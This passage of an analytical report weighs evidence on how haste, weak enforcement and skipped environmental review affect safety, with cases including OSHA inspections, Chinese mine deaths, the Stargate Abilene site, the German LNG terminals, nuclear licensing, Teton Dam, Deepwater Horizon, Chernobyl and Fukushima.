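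That is consistent with a trade-off between speed and safety. But inspectors may also have become stricter after a disaster, so slower work may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Random inspections

Inspectors often visit after an accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than uninspected ones even if inspections make them safer. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

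California's safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some dangerous workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The number and cost of injuries both fell after an inspection, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study.

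The safer firms did not seem to lose business. Levine (2012) told Congress that he and his colleagues had found no discernible effect on firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, though a sample of this size could miss a small loss. The contrast with the coal mines may arise because inspectors mostly find hazards that are cheap to fix, such as a missing guard on a machine, whereas a mine that fears a disaster may have to slow down.

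The same economists later studied federal inspections that OSHA had allocated at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Those figures imply that a typical workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection, so an inspection would probably prevent fewer injuries at a safer workplace. The economists estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

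These results may not carry over to a large construction site. Each of the California firms had a single plant, according to a summary of the study by D3, a research institute at Harvard. A data-centre site can have dozens of contractors, most of whom leave long before five years are up. An inspection would have its full effect only if they took their better habits to the next site.

One more inspection is also a small change in oversight. The uninspected firms still had to obey the same laws and had other reasons to prevent accidents. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, cites an estimate that workers' compensation insurance reduces workplace deaths by 22%, partly because employers with bad records pay higher premiums. The 9% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of an extra inspection, but we can't reliably use it to predict what would happen if enforcement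 stopped altogether.

### Political connections and deaths in China

Chinese companies run by former officials are a closer example of what happens without enforcement. Until 2001, the ministry that had to increase coal output was also responsible for mine safety, much like the American Atomic Energy Commission with reactors. A new national safety agency then took over, but it left most enforcement to local boards, which often relied on officials whose careers depended on economic growth. In 2003, Chinese mines had 30 times as many deaths per ton of coal as South African mines, according to researchers cited in Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015). That ratio exaggerates the difference in risk to each miner if Chinese mines used more workers per ton.

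Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, collected records of 1,332 deaths between 2008 and 2013 at listed companies in mining, metals, chemicals, oil and construction. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank. Connected companies averaged 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. The rate at connected companies was still about three times as high after they adjusted for differences such as size, industry and province. Companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period had a death rate more than twice as high when they had one.

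Connected companies also seemed to face less enforcement before anyone died. In years without deaths, newspapers reported major safety violations at none of the companies while they had a connected executive, compared with 4.6% when the same group of companies had no such executive. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in nine, so it is weak evidence by itself. But environmental regulators also fined these companies less often when they were connected, in 7% of years compared with 17%. After a fatal accident the apparent protection disappeared, and newspapers reported safety violations at about 16% of companies whether or not they were connected.

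From 2004, China's central government gave each province a ceiling on workplace deaths. Many provinces then made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets. Fisman and Wang found that these rules were associated with lower death rates, mainly at politically connected companies, as one would expect if officials had previously been lenient with them. But provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and officials who need a low death count have a reason to hide deaths.

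Poor records are a problem for the whole study. The rate at unconnected companies was 2.4 deaths per 100,000 employees, which is hard to believe of Chinese mines, smelters and building firms. Construction Owners' *Construction Deaths Fall in 2024* (2026) gives a higher American average, 3.3, for all jobs, including office work. The share of companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold in 2008, when stricter disclosure rules took effect, and many deaths probably still went unrecorded. The true gap is smaller than it looks if unconnected companies hid more deaths, and larger if connected companies did. Fisman and Wang found little sign that differences in reporting explained their result, although they suspected that connected coal mines concealed some deaths.

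The study is also observational. A company that plans to cut corners may hire a former official for protection, and removing the official would not make that company safe. The estimate has also changed. An earlier draft, *The mortality cost of political connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2013), put the death rate at connected companies at five times that of the others. Weak enforcement probably cost lives, but "two to three times" is a rough figure.

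### Injuries at data-centre sites

Records from the present build-out are much harder to interpret. The flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project backed by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a TIME investigation (Chow, 2026), describes three accidents there in 2025 that broke workers' legs.

The reports on three injuries each describe a different problem. In May a mini excavator pinned a worker who was helping guide it, and OSHA faulted the contractor for not training workers in the dangers of reversing. A week later, 1,400 pounds of glass panels fell on another worker's leg. The subcontractor told OSHA that its employees had been "in a rush". In July a jack slipped and knocked a worker off a ladder, and OSHA found that the equipment was not designed for the job.

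The fines were too small to give a contractor much reason to slow down. OSHA withdrew a $5,674 fine for the excavator accident after the contractor contested it and blamed the worker, and cut a fine for the ladder accident from $21,000 to $13,000.

Chow also found records of 14 emergency calls from the site since December 2024. These are a poor measure of safety because some calls were for illness, including an apparent heart attack, and the records do not include an October 2025 accident alleged in a delivery driver's lawsuit. Two electricians described unusually lax safety practices, and one said he had worked 60-hour weeks in the Texas summer. The main contractor said it had found no credible evidence of systemic problems.

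Oracle said that the site's incident rate was about 2.5 times lower than the industry's, but declined to give TIME the data. It said that some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours there, or about 10,000 years of full-time work. American builders record a little over two injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so an average site would have recorded more than 200 injuries over that many hours. If Oracle's claim is right, the site recorded about 90, but three fractures and 14 emergency calls are compatible with either number.

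Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, but one site has too few of them to settle the matter. The American construction industry had 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to Construction Owners. At that rate, a site would average about 0.9 deaths over 10,000 full-time worker-years and have roughly a 40% chance of having none. One worker died at Abilene in October 2025. The contractor said the death was unrelated to working conditions, but police were still waiting for the autopsy results when Chow wrote.

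Under-reporting makes Oracle's comparison even less certain. Employers keep their own injury logs, and a 2009 GAO report found that both employers and workers had reasons not to record every injury. Chow also cites a 2004 study that estimated official logs missed 33% to 69% of work-related injuries and illnesses. At Abilene, many workers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and responsibility for safety was divided among layers of subcontractors.

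But other employers under-report injuries too, which lowers the industry average. For under-reporting alone to explain Oracle's figure, the managers at Abilene would have to record injuries only 40% as completely as other employers do. If a typical employer records half of all injuries, they would be recording a fifth. That is possible, but neither the non-disclosure agreements nor the electricians' accounts establish it. The site may instead be safer than average or have a different mix of jobs.

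Poor reporting can also mislead inspectors. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, OSHA's records show that when the agency chooses workplaces by injury rate alone, it visits many firms that follow the rules and misses dangerous ones that report few injuries. An employer that keeps poor records could therefore escape attention under the proposal by Johnson and colleagues to send inspectors where they expect the most injuries.

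A higher death rate on data centre projects might not show up in national figures, which do not separate data centres from other construction. The 2024 death rate in construction was the lowest since 2011, even though employment had grown. But if, for example, 2% of builders worked on data centres and died at twice the usual rate, the national rate would rise by only about 0.2 per 100,000, half as much as it fell that year. The 2024 figures also predate most of the work at Abilene.

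### How much each cause can account for

The American studies suggest that speed and oversight have effects of similar size. Doubling the price of a metal raises the injury rate at mines by perhaps 11%, somewhat less than the 16% rise in accidents that Fishback and Jaworski found in wartime America. One inspection reduces serious injuries by about 9%. At face value, these estimates imply that an extra inspection would almost cancel the effect of a doubled price (1.11 × 0.91 ≈ 1.01). An extra inspection would probably achieve less in a mine, because inspectors already visit several times a year.

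The Chinese study suggests that oversight could have a much larger effect. After Fisman and Wang's adjustments, connected companies had about 0.05 more deaths per 1,000 employees than similar unconnected ones, which is 60% of the connected companies' total of 0.084. That 60% is best read as an upper limit on the share of deaths at connected companies due to weak enforcement, because these companies may have differed in other ways that the adjustments missed.

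These percentages can't be added together or used to rank the causes, because the American studies count mostly nonfatal injuries, while the Chinese one counts deaths. The causes also overlap. Mines broke more safety rules when prices rose, so part of what looks like the effect of speed is rule-breaking that stricter enforcement might have prevented. Separating the two effects would require varying the pace of work and the amount of oversight independently, which none of these studies did.

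Hurrying probably raises the injury rate by about a tenth where inspectors remain active, and inexperienced workers account for part of that increase. Deaths may double or triple where companies can ignore inspectors. These rough estimates suggest that a government that wants to build fast would cause more harm by dismantling enforcement than by speeding up work under it, though the evidence for the larger effect is weaker.

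## When has skipping review done no visible harm, and what does review cost?

Governments in a hurry often skip the studies that officials must finish before construction starts. These are separate from site inspections, which find faults in work already under way. There is a serious case for skipping the studies, because people can die while a useful plant waits for approval, and some projects that went ahead without a study opened early and have done no visible harm.

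### What a year's delay costs

A clean power plant with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, about the size of one large reactor, produces 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if it runs 90% of the time (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9). Suppose the plant opens a year late and coal plants supply that electricity instead. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused 24.5 deaths per TWh, and that accidents, mostly in mines, added about 0.1. At the combined rate, the delay would cause about 194 deaths.

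Nobody can identify which people died from coal plant pollution, because their heart or lung disease might have had another cause. Officials may face an inquiry if they approve a dangerous plant, but they rarely have to answer for deaths from coal plants that keep running because they delayed a safe replacement. They therefore have a reason to ask for more study than is good for public health.

The number of deaths caused by a delay depends heavily on what the new plant replaces. Markandya and Wilkinson estimate 2.8 deaths per TWh for gas, so if the plant replaces gas, a year's delay would cause about 22 deaths. American coal plants have also become much cleaner. Henneman and colleagues, in *Science* in 2023, attributed about 1,600 deaths in 2020 to fine particles from American coal plants, which generated roughly 770 TWh that year. That is about 2 deaths per TWh, or 16 deaths for a year's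 delay. None of these figures includes deaths from climate change. A plant that opens a year late may also close a year later and so offset some of these deaths, though by then it will probably be replacing something cleaner than coal.

Counting only lives, a check that takes a year is justified if it prevents more deaths than the delay causes. At the European death rate for coal, it would have to prevent 194 deaths per plant on average, which no study of a solar farm could plausibly do. But for a dam whose failure would kill 26,000 people, the lowest estimate for Banqiao, a check would only need to cut the chance of failure by about 0.75 percentage points (194 ÷ 26,000). The same calculation applies to closing working reactors after an accident elsewhere.

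### The Los Angeles freeways

On 17 January 1994 an earthquake in Los Angeles brought down two bridges on the Santa Monica Freeway, which carried about 300,000 vehicles a day. California's environmental law already exempted such emergency repairs, and the governor suspended the usual contracting rules. The state invited a few firms to bid at short notice instead of advertising the job for months.

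The winner, C.C. Myers, had 140 days to replace the bridges, with a $200,000 bonus for each day it finished early and an equal penalty for each day it was late. Its crews worked around the clock and finished in 66 days, earning a bonus of about $14.8 million, roughly as much as the company's original bid. State officials had estimated that the closure cost the local economy about $1 million a day, so the bonus was much smaller than the losses avoided by finishing early.

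The state dropped the environmental study and the slow bidding process, but it kept the engineering checks. Its engineers designed the new bridges to stricter earthquake standards than the old ones had met, and its inspectors supervised the work. An environmental study would have added little information, because the new bridges stood in the same place and carried the same traffic as the old ones. The new bridges have not been through another earthquake as strong, so their record is not a full test of their design and construction.

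American law treats much other rebuilding similarly. The Stafford Act exempts many federally funded repairs after disasters from NEPA. In *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Burdick, Wagner and Gehin (2025) cite this exemption as a precedent for exempting new reactors, which they also consider urgent. But the exemption mostly covers putting back what was there before, and does not cover new flood defences, for example. A new reactor has no predecessor whose effects people already know.

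### Germany's first floating gas terminal

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The quickest fix was to charter a ship that stores the liquid, warms it back into gas and sends it ashore by pipeline. In May 2022 the German parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act. S&P Global reports that the act temporarily exempted such terminals from some requirements, mainly those on environmental impact assessment, the European counterpart of an American impact statement. The first terminal opened at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast, on 17 December.

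Chancellor Olaf Scholz claimed a world record for the Wilhelmshaven LNG terminal, at less than 200 days from planning to commissioning, according to the German Federal Government's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed*. Niedersachsen Ports' *Wilhelmshaven* gives a figure of 194 days, but this covers only the jetty, which was ready a month before the terminal opened. Leibniz IRS's *Konflikte um LNG Infrastruktur* dates the start of construction to April, so the whole project took about eight months, which is still remarkably fast.

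Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* attributes the speed to exceptional permits and the missing impact assessment. Lower Saxony's water agency, NLWKN, later exempted a second terminal at the same port. Its *Vermerk zur Gewährung der Ausnahme von den Anforderungen* (2024) estimated that skipping the assessment would save several months to more than half a year. Most of that time would have gone on the developer's studies, a month for the public to read and comment on the documents, and the agency's written evaluation. A similar delay in 2022 could have pushed the first terminal past the winter for which Germany wanted it. But the builders also had a ship that already existed, an older jetty to extend, and plans that the operator, Uniper, had left over from an earlier project.

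The state kept many of its other checks. The day before the opening, the local industrial inspectorate, the Staatliches Gewerbeaufsichtsamt Oldenburg, issued a 118-page operating permit, the *Immissionsschutzrechtliche Genehmigung* (2022). The permit limited emissions from the ship's boilers, required continuous measurements and obliged Uniper to set up its own fire brigade. The inspectorate also found that an accident at the terminal could set off or worsen one at the neighbouring Vynova chemical works. It answered objections about tourism and fishing, so the public still had some chance to comment.

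#### The dispute over chlorine

The inspectorate barred the ship from warming the gas with seawater until the water agency had separately approved the discharge. The ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, makes chlorine from the seawater to stop mussels and barnacles from growing in its pipes. Some of that chlorine and the compounds it forms flow back into the Jade, a bay next to the Wadden Sea national park. The water agency allowed this within set limits. Environmental groups objected that the discharge would harm marine life and that cleaner methods were available.

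In 2021, after a full environmental study, the planning minister of the Australian state of Victoria rejected a terminal at Crib Point that was to use the same ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, largely because of what it would discharge into a protected wetland. Germany, unlike Australia, was facing a winter without Russian gas, so its government might reasonably have accepted more damage. Wilhelmshaven's second terminal also had no impact assessment, but its operator chose a ship that uses ultrasound instead of chlorine, so public pressure and the water permit may be enough to get cleaner equipment.

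The first terminal has had no known serious accident. Damage to marine life would appear more slowly and be harder to separate from the effects of the rest of the harbour, so the lack of visible harm is weaker evidence about marine life than about the risk of fires and explosions.

#### How long the emergency lasted

The approvals also raised doubts. Leibniz IRS reports that construction began a month before the exemption became law, which fed suspicion that officials had fixed the outcome in advance. The water agency formally approved the new part of the jetty on 4 October 2022, about six weeks before it was finished. Legal scholar Kment examined whether the exemption complied with European law.

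By the second exemption, in May 2024, Germany's gas stores were 67% full after the winter, and the national regulator considered supply stable. NLWKN argued that a pipeline could still fail, and noted that the Federal Administrative Court had agreed the crisis continued. NLWKN also said skipping the assessment was necessary for the terminal to open that summer. The terminal did not start until 2025, so the exemption probably saved no time. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2026), a campaign group that opposes the terminals, argues that Europe's gas demand is falling while its import capacity has grown.

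### What reactor reviews have found

Supporters of exempting American reactors from review often cite the finding that no environmental review of a new reactor between 2000 and 2020 predicted a large adverse impact. Reason's *Energy Department Moves To Fast-Track Advanced Nuclear Reactor Approvals* takes this finding from a Columbia University report, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2025), and quotes Burdick and colleagues, who rely on the same report. The report drew the finding from the NRC's own impact statements for eight projects with 14 planned reactors, so all of these sources rely on the same evidence.

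NRC staff rate an effect as small if people would hardly notice it, moderate if it noticeably alters a resource such as a river, and large if it could destabilise that resource. In the eight projects, the moderate effects came mostly from new power lines, traffic and housing shortages. The staff never disputed that a utility needed the power or found a site or energy source environmentally preferable to the one proposed. But in the six environmental impact statements written from scratch, the chapter on alternatives averaged 249 pages, more than a quarter of the total.

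The studies have also become slower. Bowen and Ponangi found that environmental review took an average of 1.45 years in a sample of 26 construction permits from the 1970s. All six of the later statements written from scratch took more than two years, and two took nearly six. NRC staff spent between 31,000 and 157,000 hours on each of the eight projects, counting safety and environmental reviews together. At 2023 rates, those hours would cost the applicant $9 million to $47 million. This is a serious expense for a small company, but it is small compared with the more than $30 billion cost of the two reactors at Vogtle.

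However, the environmental study did not delay any of the eight licences, because the NRC's safety review ran at the same time and always took longer, though sometimes by only a month. Dropping the environmental study alone would therefore have saved little or no time, and few or no lives. Dropping it could matter more in future if safety reviews become faster. The study took longer than the safety review for four of six early site permits and for two recent test-reactor projects. Of the 14 planned reactors, only the two at Vogtle operate today. Their first impact statement took less than two years, while Unit 3 entered service more than seven years late.

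#### Does review change projects before the verdict?

The finding also covers only predicted effects, not measured ones, and only projects that received a licence. Defenders of review reply that most of its benefit comes before any verdict. A utility that knows the NRC will examine its site has a reason to choose a good one and to reduce the damage in its first design. In 1971 the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan agreed to add cooling towers to settle with groups that opposed its licence. The eight verdicts could mean that every applicant made such changes early enough to avoid a prediction of large impact, or that reactors are harmless and review is useless.

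Other cases give defenders of review some support. At Southaven, xAI did not wait for a permit, and most of the turbines lacked the usual pollution control. At Crib Point, a full study led to a refusal. Their argument is less convincing for the long chapters on alternative energy sources in reviews, because utilities already agree with state commissions on what they need to build.

Bowen and Ponangi proposed shortening those chapters and settling common questions once for all reactors, but not abolishing review. Burdick and colleagues used the finding to argue that Congress should exempt all new nuclear projects from NEPA, and listed 36 federal laws and regulations that might still apply, including the Clean Water Act. Their laboratory has an interest in the outcome. E&E News' *DOE-led nuclear licensing gains traction under Trump* reports that they also want the Energy Department, advised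 by their laboratory, to become the main safety regulator for advanced reactors.

The NRC has since adopted something closer to the Columbia proposals. On 24 April 2026 it published a general environmental impact statement for new reactors, which lets applicants rely on its conclusions about many common effects, according to Global ELR's *NRC Finalizes Generic Environmental Impact Statement for New Nuclear Reactors* (2026). In the 2024 draft, staff thought they could settle 100 of 121 issues this way and left 19 for study at each site. The NRC also approved a shorter environmental assessment for four reactors at a chemical plant in Texas. The project was the first commercial reactor project since NEPA became law to go without a full impact statement, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews*.

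Safety reviews can become faster too. The NRC renewed the licences of two reactors at Plant Hatch in Georgia in under 12 months, while earlier renewals of that type averaged about two and a half years, according to Nuclear News (2026). Both reactors had decades of operating records, so the time saved may not carry over to new designs.

### The Reactor Pilot Program

The Energy Department went much further with its pilot programme for experimental reactors. Brumfiel found that its rewritten orders no longer require companies to keep radiation doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can, a principle known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). Without it, companies could use less concrete shielding or give workers longer shifts. The department also stopped requiring one engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system, and cut its security directives from over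 500 pages to 23. The new orders only advise companies to avoid discharging radioactivity into public sewers, which the old orders mostly prohibited.

The department still reviewed safety. About 30 of its own experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC examined 11 designs, and the companies had to submit safety analyses. But each company also had a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The team's members reported directly to the energy secretary, though the department said the team had no authority over the reviewers. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, doubted that the cuts would save much time, because detailed rules had spelled out how contractors could comply.

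A company has to ask for the NEPA exclusion of February 2026, according to NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026), and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the department must still check for "extraordinary circumstances" that could make a project harmful. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, told NPR that the exclusion suited some of the reactors because the department's earlier reactors had shown no significant environmental effects. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the new designs had existed mostly on paper, so they needed more scrutiny.

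Three companies met the president's deadline of 4 July 2026, according to Nuclear News (2026). Antares announced on 4 June that its Mark-0 reactor in Idaho had become critical. The department announced on 18 June that Valar Atomics' reactor in Utah had done the same, and Deployable Energy's reactor in Idaho followed by 1 July. The president had ordered the programme only about 13 months earlier.

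#### Why a zero-power test shows little about accidents

A reactor is critical when each atom that splits causes, on average, one more to split, so the chain reaction sustains itself. This can happen at almost any power, even a few watts. The Antares and Valar tests ran at "zero power", meaning the reactors produced almost no heat. Such a test checks whether the fuel and controls behave as the designers predicted.

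It does not check how the reactor handles heat, which is the main problem in most severe accidents. Splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments that keep producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction. A reactor that has run for a year at 1 megawatt still gives off about 65 kilowatts just after shutdown and about 5 kilowatts after a day. If nothing removes this heat, it can melt or damage the fuel, as it did at Fukushima in 2011, and some of the fragments can escape.

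A reactor running at 10 watts makes these fragments 100,000 times more slowly, so an accident could release very little. Antares built the Mark-0 without a system for removing heat. Designers of small reactors say theirs can lose heat safely without pumps. They may well be right, but testing that claim requires running a reactor at power.

Low power does not protect the operators from every accident. In 1961 three men at a small Army reactor in Idaho died after one of them pulled a control rod too far out while the reactor was shut down. Three successful tests would also be weak evidence, even at full power. If each reactor had a 50% chance of an accident, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three avoided one.

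Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that supports nuclear power, dismissed the July milestone in Nuclear News as "noise". By then the looser rules were already spreading. On 1 July the NRC proposed a major overhaul of reactor licensing and the removal of the ALARA wording from its own rules, though the dose limits would stay the same. It made these proposals before seeing how the pilot reactors would perform at power.

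### Teton Dam

A project can also pass environmental review and then fail. The Bureau of Reclamation, which builds federal dams in the western United States, published an impact statement for Teton Dam in Idaho in 1971. Environmental groups sued, partly because they thought the statement was inadequate, but a federal appeals court ruled for the government in 1974. On 5 June 1976 the 305-foot earth dam collapsed while its reservoir was filling for the first time, killing eleven people.

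The volcanic rock beside the dam was full of cracks. The Bureau's engineers pumped grout into it and cut deep trenches, which they filled with windblown silt to block the water. But silt erodes easily, and the builders had not sealed all the cracks in the trench walls. Water got into the trench, washed out the silt and opened a tunnel through the dam. Workers noticed muddy water early that morning, and the dam broke just before noon.

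Haste may have played a small part. The Bureau had relaxed its usual limit on how fast the reservoir could rise, and the main outlet was unfinished, so operators could not release enough water to slow the rise. Slower filling would have given operators more time to notice leaks, but it would not have sealed the rock.

The impact statement mainly covered topics like fish, wildlife and the land the reservoir would flood. Nobody outside the Bureau had to approve the foundation, so the agency that wanted the dam also judged whether it was safe. Federal geologists had drafted a warning in 1973, but it was mostly about earthquakes, and the Bureau received a milder version.

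The independent panel that investigated the dam's collapse blamed the design for relying on silt without enough protection against leaks. Outside engineers could have questioned that from the drawings, so a few weeks of independent engineering review might have saved the dam. A longer study of the river's trout would have delayed construction without making the dam safer.

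## When does a disaster stop a build-out, and for how long?

The Bureau of Reclamation never rebuilt Teton Dam. It went on building dams elsewhere, but it began asking outside engineers to review its major designs.

Accidents slow build-outs in several ways. A stop at one site affects only the facility that failed. A fleet-wide stop affects every facility of the same design or in the same industry, including those with nothing wrong. A lasting rule lets work continue but adds a step to every later project, as the Bureau's outside reviews did.

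Suppose a country is building 100 reactors. It loses one reactor-year of operation if one site stops for a year, and 100 if all of them stop. If a rule adds three months to each project, the country loses 25 reactor-years for every 100 reactors it builds, so after 400 reactors the loss equals that of the year-long fleet-wide stop.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven people died, and oil leaked from the seabed until 15 July.

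The Minerals Management Service, which both leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated them, had not studied the particular risks of BP's well. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010), the service used categorical exclusions to approve BP's exploration plan and its four drilling permits. It approved two of the permits on the day BP applied, one of them five days before the explosion. The exclusion dated from 1986, when companies had drilled at least 330 deepwater wells in the Gulf, compared with more than 3,700 by 2010.

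The well had gone through two full impact statements and an environmental assessment before the exclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. But the impact statements covered large areas of sea, and they predicted that oil from a deepwater spill would break down on its way to shore and do minimal damage. In 2000, analysts at the Minerals Management Service had estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days, and BP took 86 days to stop the leak in 2010. The analysts had recommended more research, but the service decided that none of it was critical enough to hold up drilling.

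A study of the Macondo well might have led officials to require capping equipment in advance, which could have shortened the spill. The study probably would not have prevented the explosion, because the immediate causes included failed cement and a misread pressure test in the last hours of the job.

#### The drilling ban and the permits

The Interior Department banned most deepwater drilling on 28 May 2010. A court lifted the ban on 22 June, and on 12 July the department imposed new suspensions based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). Production from existing wells continued, and drilling in shallow water officially continued too. Democracy Now!'s *US Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010) reports that the ban halted 36 rigs.

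The department lifted the suspensions on 12 October, about seven weeks early. But each company now had to show that it could quickly obtain equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it had followed all the rules (Department of the Interior, *Salazar*, 2010). On 28 February 2011, the regulator, BOEMRE, approved the first deepwater permit since the explosion (BOEMRE, 2011). The ban formally lasted four and a half months, but no company received a deepwater permit until nine months after it began.

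Even shallow-water drilling, which was exempt, slowed down. Before the accident, the government issued about 12 shallow-water permits a month, but it issued only 12 in the following six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010). In *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), staff of the Republican-led House Oversight Committee called the delay a "permitorium". They noted that permits used to take two weeks, and that officials issued no new deepwater permit until a judge ordered them to act on five applications. The committee was hostile to the administration, but the dates support its complaint. The industry also caused some of the delay, because oil companies did not have a shared system for capping a deepwater well ready until February 2011.

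In March 2011 the Department of the Interior approved the first new deepwater exploration plan, from Shell, after an environmental assessment of the site (*Interior Approves First Gulf of Mexico Deepwater Exploration Plan*, 2011). Oil production in the federal waters of the Gulf fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.25 million in 2013 and did not pass its 2010 level until 2016. The ban on deepwater drilling probably explains much of the drop, because deepwater fields decline quickly without new wells.

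The rule has since become less of an obstacle. The department's 2025 procedures allow only about 14 days for such an assessment, and in December 2025 the department held a lease sale covering 80 million acres of the Gulf.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 stopped the plant only briefly. Operators restarted the first of its three undamaged reactors within six months and the last within 20 months, and the plant kept producing electricity until December 2000. The Soviet government modified other reactors of the same design but did not close them all.

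Elsewhere, the slowdown lasted much longer. About 20 new reactors a year started up in the 15 years before the Chernobyl accident, but only about four a year were starting up five years after it, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). The world's nuclear capacity kept growing, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to measure how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused. They compared the growth in operating reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. Growth fell by an average of 0.3 reactors per country per year. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7. In the others, they found no change in the simplest comparison, but a fall of about 0.3 when they adjusted for income or for each country's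 earlier trend.

Makarin and colleagues think that coal, oil and gas interests used the public's fear of nuclear power. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, MPs sponsored by a miners' union each made about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, while the average MP made one every four years. The British result is more convincing because American companies may have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

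The slowdown may have reduced safety too. Without new reactors, democracies kept their old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Older reactors have more accidents, according to a record of incidents since 1950.

#### The estimate of 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer reactors over 38 years (0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years). They also estimate that each additional nuclear plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life by replacing fuels that pollute the air. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 318 million years of life. They warn readers not to take that figure literally, and there are good reasons to think it is far too high.

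Most reactors that opened in the 1980s were ordered in the 1960s and 1970s, so a drop in openings immediately after April 1986 mostly reflects earlier decisions. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for three decades. The study nevertheless extends the earlier trend and attributes the resulting shortfall of 173 American reactors to Chernobyl. An accident can delay plants that are nearly finished, and Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, did find longer construction delays in democracies, but such delays can't explain the absence of reactors that nobody had ordered.

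The multiplication also mixes units, because the 389 are reactors, while the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have two or more reactors. Even for a whole plant, 816,000 life-years is high. At the European death rate for coal, a 1-gigawatt nuclear plant that replaced coal would prevent 194 deaths a year. If each victim would have lost ten years of life, the plant would save about 78,000 life-years over 40 years, less than a tenth of the study's figure.

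The slowdown also had other well-documented causes. According to Scientific American, American officials in 1974 expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but 500 would have met its average demand in 2016. High construction costs also discouraged utilities. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) notes that only a handful of statistical studies have examined how accidents affect reactor building. In one of them, Fuhrmann (2012) found that economic development was associated with more construction.

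Chernobyl's effect is clearest in individual countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) adjusted for earlier opinions and found that Swedish voters in places with more radioactive fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Chernobyl certainly stopped some reactors, but probably far fewer than 389.

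Nuclear power supplied about a third of Europe's electricity in 1990 and now supplies about 15%, according to Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026). European governments have recently become friendlier to it. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called the retreat from nuclear power a strategic mistake.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. At the time, Japan's 54 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity.

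After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors stopped for the inspections required about every 13 months, and officials and local governors would not let them restart. The government never ordered all of them to close at once. The last one went offline on 5 May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for 23 months.

In 2012 Japan's parliament replaced the old nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one. The new agency's stricter standards took effect in July 2013, and each reactor had to meet them before it could restart. The first reactor restarted under these standards in August 2015. By January 2026 operators had restarted 15 of the 33 usable reactors, including one that belongs to the Fukushima operator and had been idle for nearly 14 years. The requirement to meet the new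 standards has kept many reactors shut for much longer than the original fleet-wide stop.

#### Deaths from dearer electricity

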